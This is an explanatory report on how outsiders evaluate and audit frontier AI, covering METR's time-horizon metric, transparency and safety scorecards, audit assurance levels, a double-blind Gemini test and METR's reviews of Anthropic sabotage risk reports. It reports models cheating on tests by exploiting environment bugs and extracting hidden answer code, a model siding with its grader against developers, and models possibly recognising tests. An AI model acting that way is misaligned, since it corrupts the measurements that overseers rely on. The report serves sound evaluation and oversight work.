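METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of task that an agent using the model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the time horizon is not a measure of how long the agent itself can run. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

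METR starts with a set of software tasks and an estimate of how long each takes a person with the right skills. The agent then attempts the tasks, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve has the form

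ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where the results determine a and b. Each doubling of the task's length reduces the odds of success by the same factor. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(a/b).

METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes (2 hours 42 minutes) for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a wide range of uncertainty from 75 to 350 minutes. Values of a = 5.14 and b = 0.7, chosen here for illustration, would produce that estimate, since 5.14 / 0.7 ≈ 7.34 and 2^7.34 ≈ 162. On that curve, the agent would complete about 80% of tasks that take a person 41 minutes, but only 20% of tasks that take nearly 11 hours. The tasks it could complete reliably would therefore be much shorter than the 50% horizon.

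The time horizon puts very different models on one scale that people outside the field can understand. But it measures performance on software tasks with clearly scorable results, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do half of what an office worker does in a day.

By the summer of 2026 the measurement had run into serious trouble. On 26 June METR (2026) reported that it could not get a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

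| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent tries a 16-hour task ten times: it succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and tries to cheat four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Based on this task alone, its time horizon could be below, at or above 16 hours, respectively. METR had little data on long tasks to correct such differences, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the results for several of the most informative long tasks.

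No rule for scoring attempts in which an agent cheated gives a reliable measure of its ability. Counting them as failures can understate its ability, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest figure is more than 20 times as large. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

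METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement is reasonable, but outsiders can check it less easily than a time horizon measured on published tasks. Longer tasks would let testers measure longer time horizons, but testers would still have to detect cheating, which increasingly means reading transcripts with software like Docent. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes using AI-assisted transcript analysis to detect cheating in its own evaluations.

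### Permission to test

Open methods don't help with accidents that happen before release, such as the Hugging Face breach. Transluce has agreed to look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests from inside the company, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, but this work needs OpenAI's consent.

A company can also obstruct tests of a model already on sale by enforcing its terms of service against honest testers, which is why more than 200 researchers asked for a safe harbour in 2024. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a tester has to ask it for that help, and the company may be unable to tell the tester from a criminal. This is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven leading developers. None offered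 comprehensive protection to outside researchers, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Stanford HAI's policy brief on the paper.

Some companies give selected researchers explicit permission to examine their products, which helps those researchers but lets the company choose who they are. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less prominent researchers fear losing their accounts and perhaps their chances of a job at the company. Researchers without powerful institutions behind them may therefore avoid the most sensitive subjects.

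The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* summarises the two voluntary promises that make up Longpre and colleagues' safe harbour. The legal promise would cover good-faith researchers only if they followed established practices for reporting security flaws. The technical promise would protect their accounts. Both would cover research into any flaw, including outputs that the terms of service prohibit.

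People with bad intentions could pretend to be researchers. The reporting conditions partly address this, since someone who uses a model to commit fraud is unlikely to tell the developer how it worked. But automated systems may block researchers long before they have anything to report. Researchers could register their projects in advance or appeal after a suspension. In either case, someone other than the company should decide who counts as a researcher, because the company could exclude its critics.

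A safe harbour would be a small burden on developers compared with giving access to unreleased models, and it would not require them to reveal any secrets. Its main weakness is that a company can refuse to make the promises or later withdraw them. Stanford HAI argues that policymakers should make a safe harbour a top priority. A law could protect people who test products from companies that have made no promises, which may be the products that most need testing.

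## Public scorecards of AI companies

Docent and the time horizon help people study models. Comparing the companies behind the models is difficult because the facts are scattered across system cards, safety frameworks, legal terms and blog posts, and no two companies report the same things. Scorecards use the same questions for every company and turn the answers into a number or a grade. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, measures what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is more ambitious and grades how responsibly they behave.

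### A hundred yes-or-no questions

A foundation model, such as GPT or Claude, is a large model that can serve as the basis for many products. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored the companies that build these models for transparency. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about disclosure worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 concern its use and the company's policies after release.

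Each indicator has notes on what counts as an adequate answer. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that lacks information, such as the energy used in a rented data centre, can still earn the point if it says so and names the supplier that has the information.

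The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report answering all 100 questions. The researchers wrote the reports for six others using public documents, and also had an AI agent search for the same information. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 questions per company, and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check everything it found.

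Two team members then scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to respond, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.71 points between the draft and the final version. In the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers also encouraged companies to publish written replies.

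The final average for 2025 was 40.69 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, the highest score in any edition, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two smaller companies that also sell mainly to businesses. xAI and the image generator Midjourney came last with 14. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and the French company Mistral earned none. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities. Such overlap can inflate the results, as seeing an exam in advance would.

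### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) presented the latest fall as a decline in disclosure, and Wan and colleagues described it as lost progress. But only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The team produced 36 others by modifying, splitting or merging earlier indicators, and 55 were new. Stanford University (2025) mentioned the change when it announced the scores, but a reader who sees only the averages would not know about it.

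The set of companies also changed, which explains much of the 17-point fall. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points, from 55 to 49. The five companies that dropped out had averaged a little over 60, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Some of the new questions were harder, so even the six-point fall doesn't reliably measure a change in conduct.

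The rise in 2024 has a similar weakness. The questions were the same as in 2023, but companies now wrote their own reports, whereas researchers had previously searched for the information themselves. Companies could therefore earn points for facts the researchers would not have found.

Comparing individual disclosures is more reliable than comparing averages. OpenAI named its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data, and Meta named the type of chip it had used but no longer said how many. These are real losses of transparency, but they don't show how large the overall decline was.

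### Grades from a panel of experts

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety here means a company's preparation for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

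The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey of 35 questions, some of them about the company's financial and other ties to its outside evaluators. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. The standard was absolute, so every company could pass or fail. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain. It averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

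| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | Transparency index 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | 41 (Google) |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | 31 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | 26 (Alibaba) |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | 32 |
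| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | 18 |

The nine scores average 1.27, which is a D. Existential safety was the weakest domain, with no grade above D+.

The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades, which can mislead because the institute appears to round every score down. A B- starts at 2.7, so Anthropic missed it by 0.04. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would keep its C+, and only Mistral of the three failing companies would clearly deserve an F. The widely reported finding that no company did better than a C+ therefore depends partly on a rounding rule. The institute is also inconsistent about OpenAI's grade, which is a C+ in its text and a C in its table.

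The trend is easier to interpret than Stanford's. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, with Meta failing, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, the institute kept 35 indicators, added two, on serious safety incidents and military use of AI, and added one expert to the panel. These changes are small, but both new indicators concern harm and could have lowered a company's grade even if its conduct had not changed.

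SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, publishes narrower ratings that cover only companies' published safety frameworks. It last updated them in July 2026. It assesses how a company identifies risks, how it turns them into measurable thresholds, what it does to reduce them, and who inside the company is responsible. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in its own safety frameworks domain, but its panel decides the grades. Agreement between the two organisations about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

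### A company that publishes ten documents

Suppose a company in seventh place on the transparency index, with 35 points, publishes ten existing documents that it had never released and changes nothing else. They include an organisation chart, the cost of its latest model, the energy used to train it, a whistleblower policy and the thresholds at which the company considers a risk unacceptable. Each document would satisfy one indicator.

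Its score rises to 45, moving it to fifth place, past Amazon and Google. The average for the 13 companies rises by about 0.8 points (10/13), although the other twelve have done nothing.

Outsiders now know ten more things, and they know the company could have told them earlier. They can criticise the thresholds and notice if the company quietly loosens them next year. Employees who read the whistleblower policy may find it easier to report a danger.

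Publishing documents can raise a company's score without making its model less dangerous or the company more careful, so the company is not necessarily safer than a lower-scoring rival. It gets the point for publishing its thresholds even if they would let it release a model its rivals would hold back, because the indicator doesn't assess whether the thresholds are good. A company that spent the year improving its containment of AI agents but published nothing about it would gain no points.

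The effect on the AI Safety Index would be smaller. It would also be harder to predict, because the index's expert panel can consider what a document contains, which a yes-or-no count mostly leaves out. If the documents raised the company's grade for information sharing from C to B, its overall score would rise by about 0.17 points. But the experts could also find the thresholds weak and lower its grade for safety frameworks from C to C-, which would reduce the overall score by 0.05.

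The example is plausible, since the average company gained almost as many points by responding to its draft score as the invented company gains by publishing its files. Some of those gains came from correcting the researchers' oversights and some from new disclosures, but none required a company to build or test its models differently.

### What a score measures

More transparent companies can have less safe models. The five companies in the transparency index that let people download their main model's weights averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight that did not. In December 2026 the company Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave as agents, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models with downloadable weights were generally easier to manipulate. Results also differed between tests. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models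 were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes in 62.8% of the scenarios in another test.

Behavioural tests don't reward paperwork, but the organisations that run them can have conflicts of interest too. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, and an OpenAI model exploited loopholes least often. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

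The two indexes rank the eight companies they share in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 (1 would mean the same order). This agreement is weak support for the AI Safety Index, because it could simply reflect that both indexes rely heavily on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official company reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warned that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

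#### Weights and the choice of judges

Stanford's researchers give every indicator one point, which is simple but still favors some concerns over others. The water used in training counts as much as the thresholds for unacceptable risk, and there are 12 points for how a company acquires data but only five for its analysis of risks. On those five points alone, IBM would rank first, and OpenAI would tie for second with Anthropic and AI21 Labs. Writer, whose total score is twice OpenAI's, would rank below OpenAI. Someone worried about copyright or the pay of data workers might prefer the current weights, while someone worried about catastrophe would probably give risk far more weight.

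The Future of Life Institute leaves most of this to its experts so that they can emphasise what they consider critical, though it accepts that consistency is harder as a result. Some of its indicators also contain a political judgement. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could have good reasons to reject that policy and would still do worse on the indicator.

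The institute says it chose panel members without conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. OpenAI also subpoenaed the institute. The results show no sign of a grudge, since OpenAI came second overall and first in risk assessment. However, the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one harsh or generous grader changed a company's grade. Stanford's team publishes its scored reports, which makes its judgements easier to dispute. It also disclosed that one of its lead authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team says it had already finalised the scores and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

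#### Companies that do not answer

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places on its scorecard. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, but answering also directly helps a company's score, because it fills gaps in the evidence and is itself one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai scored 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

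Stanford's index has the same problem. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Wan and colleagues tested whether the first group was more open by looking at six indicators for which the evidence has to be public anyway, such as downloadable weights or a log of changes. On those, the first group averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. The companies that wrote reports were more open, but not twice as open, so the effort a company puts into its report probably explains much of the gap in total scores.

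A company can also score low despite being open about subjects that the indicators do not cover. Wan and colleagues mention that OpenAI disclosed significantly more than Anthropic about how its models affect users' mental health after release, but no indicator covers this, and OpenAI finished 11 points behind Anthropic. A company that explains why it is withholding information gets the same zero as one that ignores the question. Google, for example, argued that its figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets when combined with other details.

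The index acknowledges that disclosure has costs but argues that they probably don't explain most of the secrecy. For example, eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough about their defences against theft of model weights to earn the point for that indicator, despite a common concern that describing such defences weakens them. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which cite security or secrecy as reasons for withholding other information. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything and still run a business, though perhaps not every kind of AI business. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build, and the developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclose the least about how much they used.

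### Whether scores change what companies do

In 2024 Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said the purpose of its index was "not to shame anybody". The institute now says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", which better describes how a scorecard might work.

There is fairly good evidence that scores have led companies to disclose more. In 2024, companies wrote reports for Stanford's index that published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and some set up internal procedures for producing these reports. All eight developers in both the 2023 and 2024 editions improved, by an average of 19 points, though OpenAI gained only one. The 2025 edition prompted some companies to describe for the first time how they protect their models from theft. The AI Safety Index has had a similar effect on a smaller scale. *AI Company Safety Practices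 Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the index's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition.

These gains have not lasted. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company said its team was too busy. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most transparent in 2023 and the least transparent in 2025, so a good ranking did not give them enough reason to maintain it. xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little by reaching the top, which would explain why Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle.

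The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expected this to improve transparency. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one, although small open-source teams had. Penalties did not begin until August. If a legal duty without penalties did not get these companies to publish, a low score probably won't either.

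There is very little evidence that a score has made any company safer. Meta's grade rose after it published a more detailed safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute notes that several companies were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law is at least as likely as the grading to have prompted the change. No company is known to have delayed a release, tested a model for longer or contained its agents better because of a grade. Some conduct got worse while the institute was grading it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which hold the top four places in the index, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

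## Audits and levels of assurance

Scorecards rank companies mainly on what they publish, while auditors also examine private material such as internal test results, decision records and unreleased versions of a model. AVERI's January 2026 framework, by Brundage and colleagues, describes how outsiders could audit frontier developers and how much confidence different kinds of audit deserve.

Assessment is the broadest term in the framework. It covers evaluation, which measures or describes a property of a system or organisation, and verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. If a developer states how much computing power it used to train a model, comparing that figure with the data centre's records is verification. Measuring how often the model helps with hacking is evaluation, whether or not the developer has claimed anything about it. In an audit, a qualified outsider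 does both systematically, using non-public evidence to verify a company's claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against a standard.

Assurance is how much confidence the auditor's work justifies in a conclusion. An auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are poor. An assurance level therefore describes the audit, not the safety of the company, although people could easily mistake it for a safety grade. Financial audits have caused similar confusion for decades, because much of the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less.

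### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red teaming; interviews with key staff | Possible now |
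| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some internals of the main systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety documents; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red teaming; comparing written policy with actual decisions | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting secrets |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
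| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all computing infrastructure; premises at short notice | Hardware checks; several independent audit teams; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

The levels differ most in how much the auditor takes on trust. If a company claims that it has not secretly trained a large and dangerous model, an AAL-1 auditor accepts its written statement. An AAL-2 auditor sees some records of how the company used its computing power, but would probably not notice a training run the company had left out of them. At AAL-3, the auditor tries to account for all the computing power, so a large hidden run should show up as a gap. An AAL-4 auditor also assumes the company may have falsified the records or tampered with the chips. Brundage and colleagues think governments might one day need this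 level to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors can thus find carelessness and honest mistakes, but a company that tried to deceive them would have a good chance of succeeding. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because nobody yet knows how to carry out the higher levels in full. They concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards.

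Rough estimates put the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at $1 million or more, and the two highest levels at several million dollars a year. The largest developers can clearly afford this, and have more reason to worry about their secrets than about the cost.

### Why the whole company is the object

An audit can give readers the wrong idea of a company even if everything in it is correct. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor examines a part of the company, or a simplified version of it, and treats it as the whole. They describe four ways this can happen.

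One problem is portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines only a developer's best-known model and may miss a more dangerous one. A developer has many models at any time, including unfinished versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company planned to use only internally, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. An audit of every Claude model on sale would have missed it.

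Configuration drift happens when a company changes the software around a model after the audit. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a chatbot resists manipulation, and in April the company lets the chatbot read web pages. Anyone who controls a web page can now try to manipulate the chatbot, so the March finding no longer applies, even though the model hasn't changed.

A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm as part of an agent that uses many tools over several hours. Readers can also mistake a test of one part for a test of the whole system. In April 2026 Anthropic published an account of the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company clarified three days later that its red teaming had covered one key component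 of a monitoring system, not the full system.

The fourth error is to judge a company's security by its best-defended system. A developer may protect its public service much better than the computers that store its model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

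They conclude that auditors should examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. A company that cannot account for its computing power may be hiding something or may not know what its staff are running. Governance matters partly because it helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a risk assessment deserves less weight if its author would have lost a bonus by delaying the release.

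AI is already hard to evaluate, and widening an audit makes it harder. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who contributed to AVERI's framework, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Each step from a model to a system, and from one system to several that interact, adds sources of variation to the results. "It's a mess," she said. An auditor who examines the whole company is therefore addressing a more important question with less reliable methods. But some parts of the audit do not require predicting how a model will behave. An auditor can determine with fair confidence whether managers followed their own release procedure, or how many people can copy the weights.

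### Standards and box-ticking

Auditors also need criteria to audit against. Brundage and colleagues suggest the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice. But a company can rewrite its own policy, as several did when they weakened their promises to pause development, and best practice in AI is still developing. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to advise him by November 2026 on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Until such standards exist, two auditors could correctly apply different criteria to the same company and disagree about whether it passed.

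Settled standards would bring a different danger, since companies could learn to satisfy them without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against leaving too much certification to the manufacturer. They recommend that auditors search for unexpected weaknesses, as security testers do when they try to break into a network, and choose their own tests instead of checking the ones the company prefers. This would make audits harder to game, but also harder to compare across companies.

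The policy researcher Keller Scholl thinks audits could do harm by reassuring people. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies that gave their highest grade to bundles of bad loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had certified those agencies, and the banks that wanted the grades paid for them. The comparison is a good argument against publishing only an audit's verdict, because investors who saw just a three-letter grade could not tell that the reasoning behind it was poor. A detailed audit report at least gives readers a chance to notice poor reasoning.

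### The double-blind test of Gemini

Auditors need access to things that companies have good reason to keep secret, and auditors have secrets of their own. When an auditor tests a model through the company's service, the company receives the test questions in readable form, and they could end up in a later model's training data. The company could instead give the auditor the model's weights, but it would risk losing its most valuable property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods were especially poor at protecting evaluators' secrets.

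Structured transparency avoids this dilemma because the parties agree beforehand what each will learn and use technical safeguards to hide the rest. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. AVERI used unpublished questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests by the industry consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

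Both tests ran in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Enclaves usually protect a customer from a cloud company, which cannot read the customer's data or secretly swap the program. But AVERI and Google shared one enclave and needed protection from each other. MINT Lab's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* explains the solution with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. If both approve a short program in advance, the enclave can run it on their secret figures and report only who is richer.

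In the puzzle, both people can read the program. But a developer does not want to reveal all the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide the code that grades the answers. The solution was to break the code into pieces too simple to contain trade secrets, and to let each side black out the rest under strict conditions. Blacked-out code may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. An evaluator can then approve code without reading it, because it cannot send the questions out of the enclave. The test starts only after both sides have approved everything.

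Each side must also know that the machine is running the code they both approved. To confirm this, the parties used hardware attestation, in which the chip produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. They can check this record against the approved code before sending in the encrypted questions and weights. After the run, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

The pilot did not fully achieve this design. Running Gemini entirely on openly available components proved too big a job, so AVERI accepted some proprietary code that it could not inspect or restrict to the approved list. Outsiders have validated Google's process for building the enclave's operating system, but they cannot rebuild a particular version to check it. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google about part of a system meant to make such trust unnecessary.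 This may be acceptable for questions about harmful content, but it would be a more serious weakness in a government's secret test of a model's hacking ability, which is one of the uses Isaac and colleagues have in mind.

An enclave alone also does not show that the weights inside it are the ones the company serves to customers. Brundage and colleagues leave that check to AAL-2 auditors, who would compare the statistical "signatures" of the two models.

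AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a score, so the public learned how the method works but not whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gives dangerous answers. The technology did not require this secrecy, because the parties choose who receives the result and could have made it public.

The pilot was still an advance on a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. OpenMined, the nonprofit that made the software for both, explains in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the earlier trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public dataset, so neither side had real secrets at stake. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a commercial product, but it was the cheapest model in its family and fitted on a single chip. The method does not yet work across the many linked chips that larger models need. The encryption itself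 slows the computation by less than 5%, MINT Lab reports, and the greater burden was the staff time spent on legal agreements and code review.

Even a perfect enclave would protect only a test of a particular model, usually a finished one. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that testing only the finished model can be too late, because bad tendencies may appear during training and no longer be visible by release. It wants outsiders to examine unfinished versions, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. In one scenario, a late version sided with its grader against the developers' wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version, so an auditor's verdict could depend heavily on which version the company handed over.

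### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outsider can also review a company's written argument that its models are safe enough. This partly makes up for the lack of a standard, because the reviewer can check whether the company's evidence supports its own conclusion. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an outside review by METR.

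METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. According to the review, METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from Anthropic's tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's abilities. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that the company knew of no reason why the test results would be misleading. It then asked for more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic had calculated the growth in computing power between models and whether any employee had formally complained about the report.

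METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that training put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure makes the reasoning weaker evidence of what the model is really doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR had no direct way to verify the figures for computing power, and it was able to interview only one employee about whether the checklist answers were accurate. That employee's account broadly matched them. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's access to the unredacted argument looks more like AAL-2, but METR still relied heavily on the company's word, so real audits may not fit neatly into one level.

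Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the published report. METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. On METR's advice, Anthropic added a summary of some of the redacted information about the differences between its models. Readers still cannot see the redacted passages, but they have METR's assessment of them as well as Anthropic's.

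An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The final version lists 3 and 9, mainly because Anthropic had improved its report by then. Readers of the final review therefore see fewer of the report's original weaknesses.

METR dealt with this differently when it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It published one review of the original report and another of Anthropic's revised version, and it recommends the first (METR, 2026). The second, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), lists everything METR dropped after Anthropic's changes, including two significant problems and six minor ones. METR also marked the points where private information from Anthropic had settled or reduced a disagreement. In one case, it learned that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks,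 and that people had then looked over those tasks.

This time METR asked more than two dozen questions and examined five redactions. It agreed that publishing the redacted passages would harm Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could safely release some of the information in one of them. Anthropic kept the right to veto the review as a whole, which METR wants to remove in future. METR made only one change after Anthropic's check before publication, rewording a minor point to reveal less about the model's training.

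METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found the evidence less convincing. It thought the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and it objected that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had reported that none of them believed the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, even with better tools. Five had at first answered otherwise, and METR wrote that all five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them.

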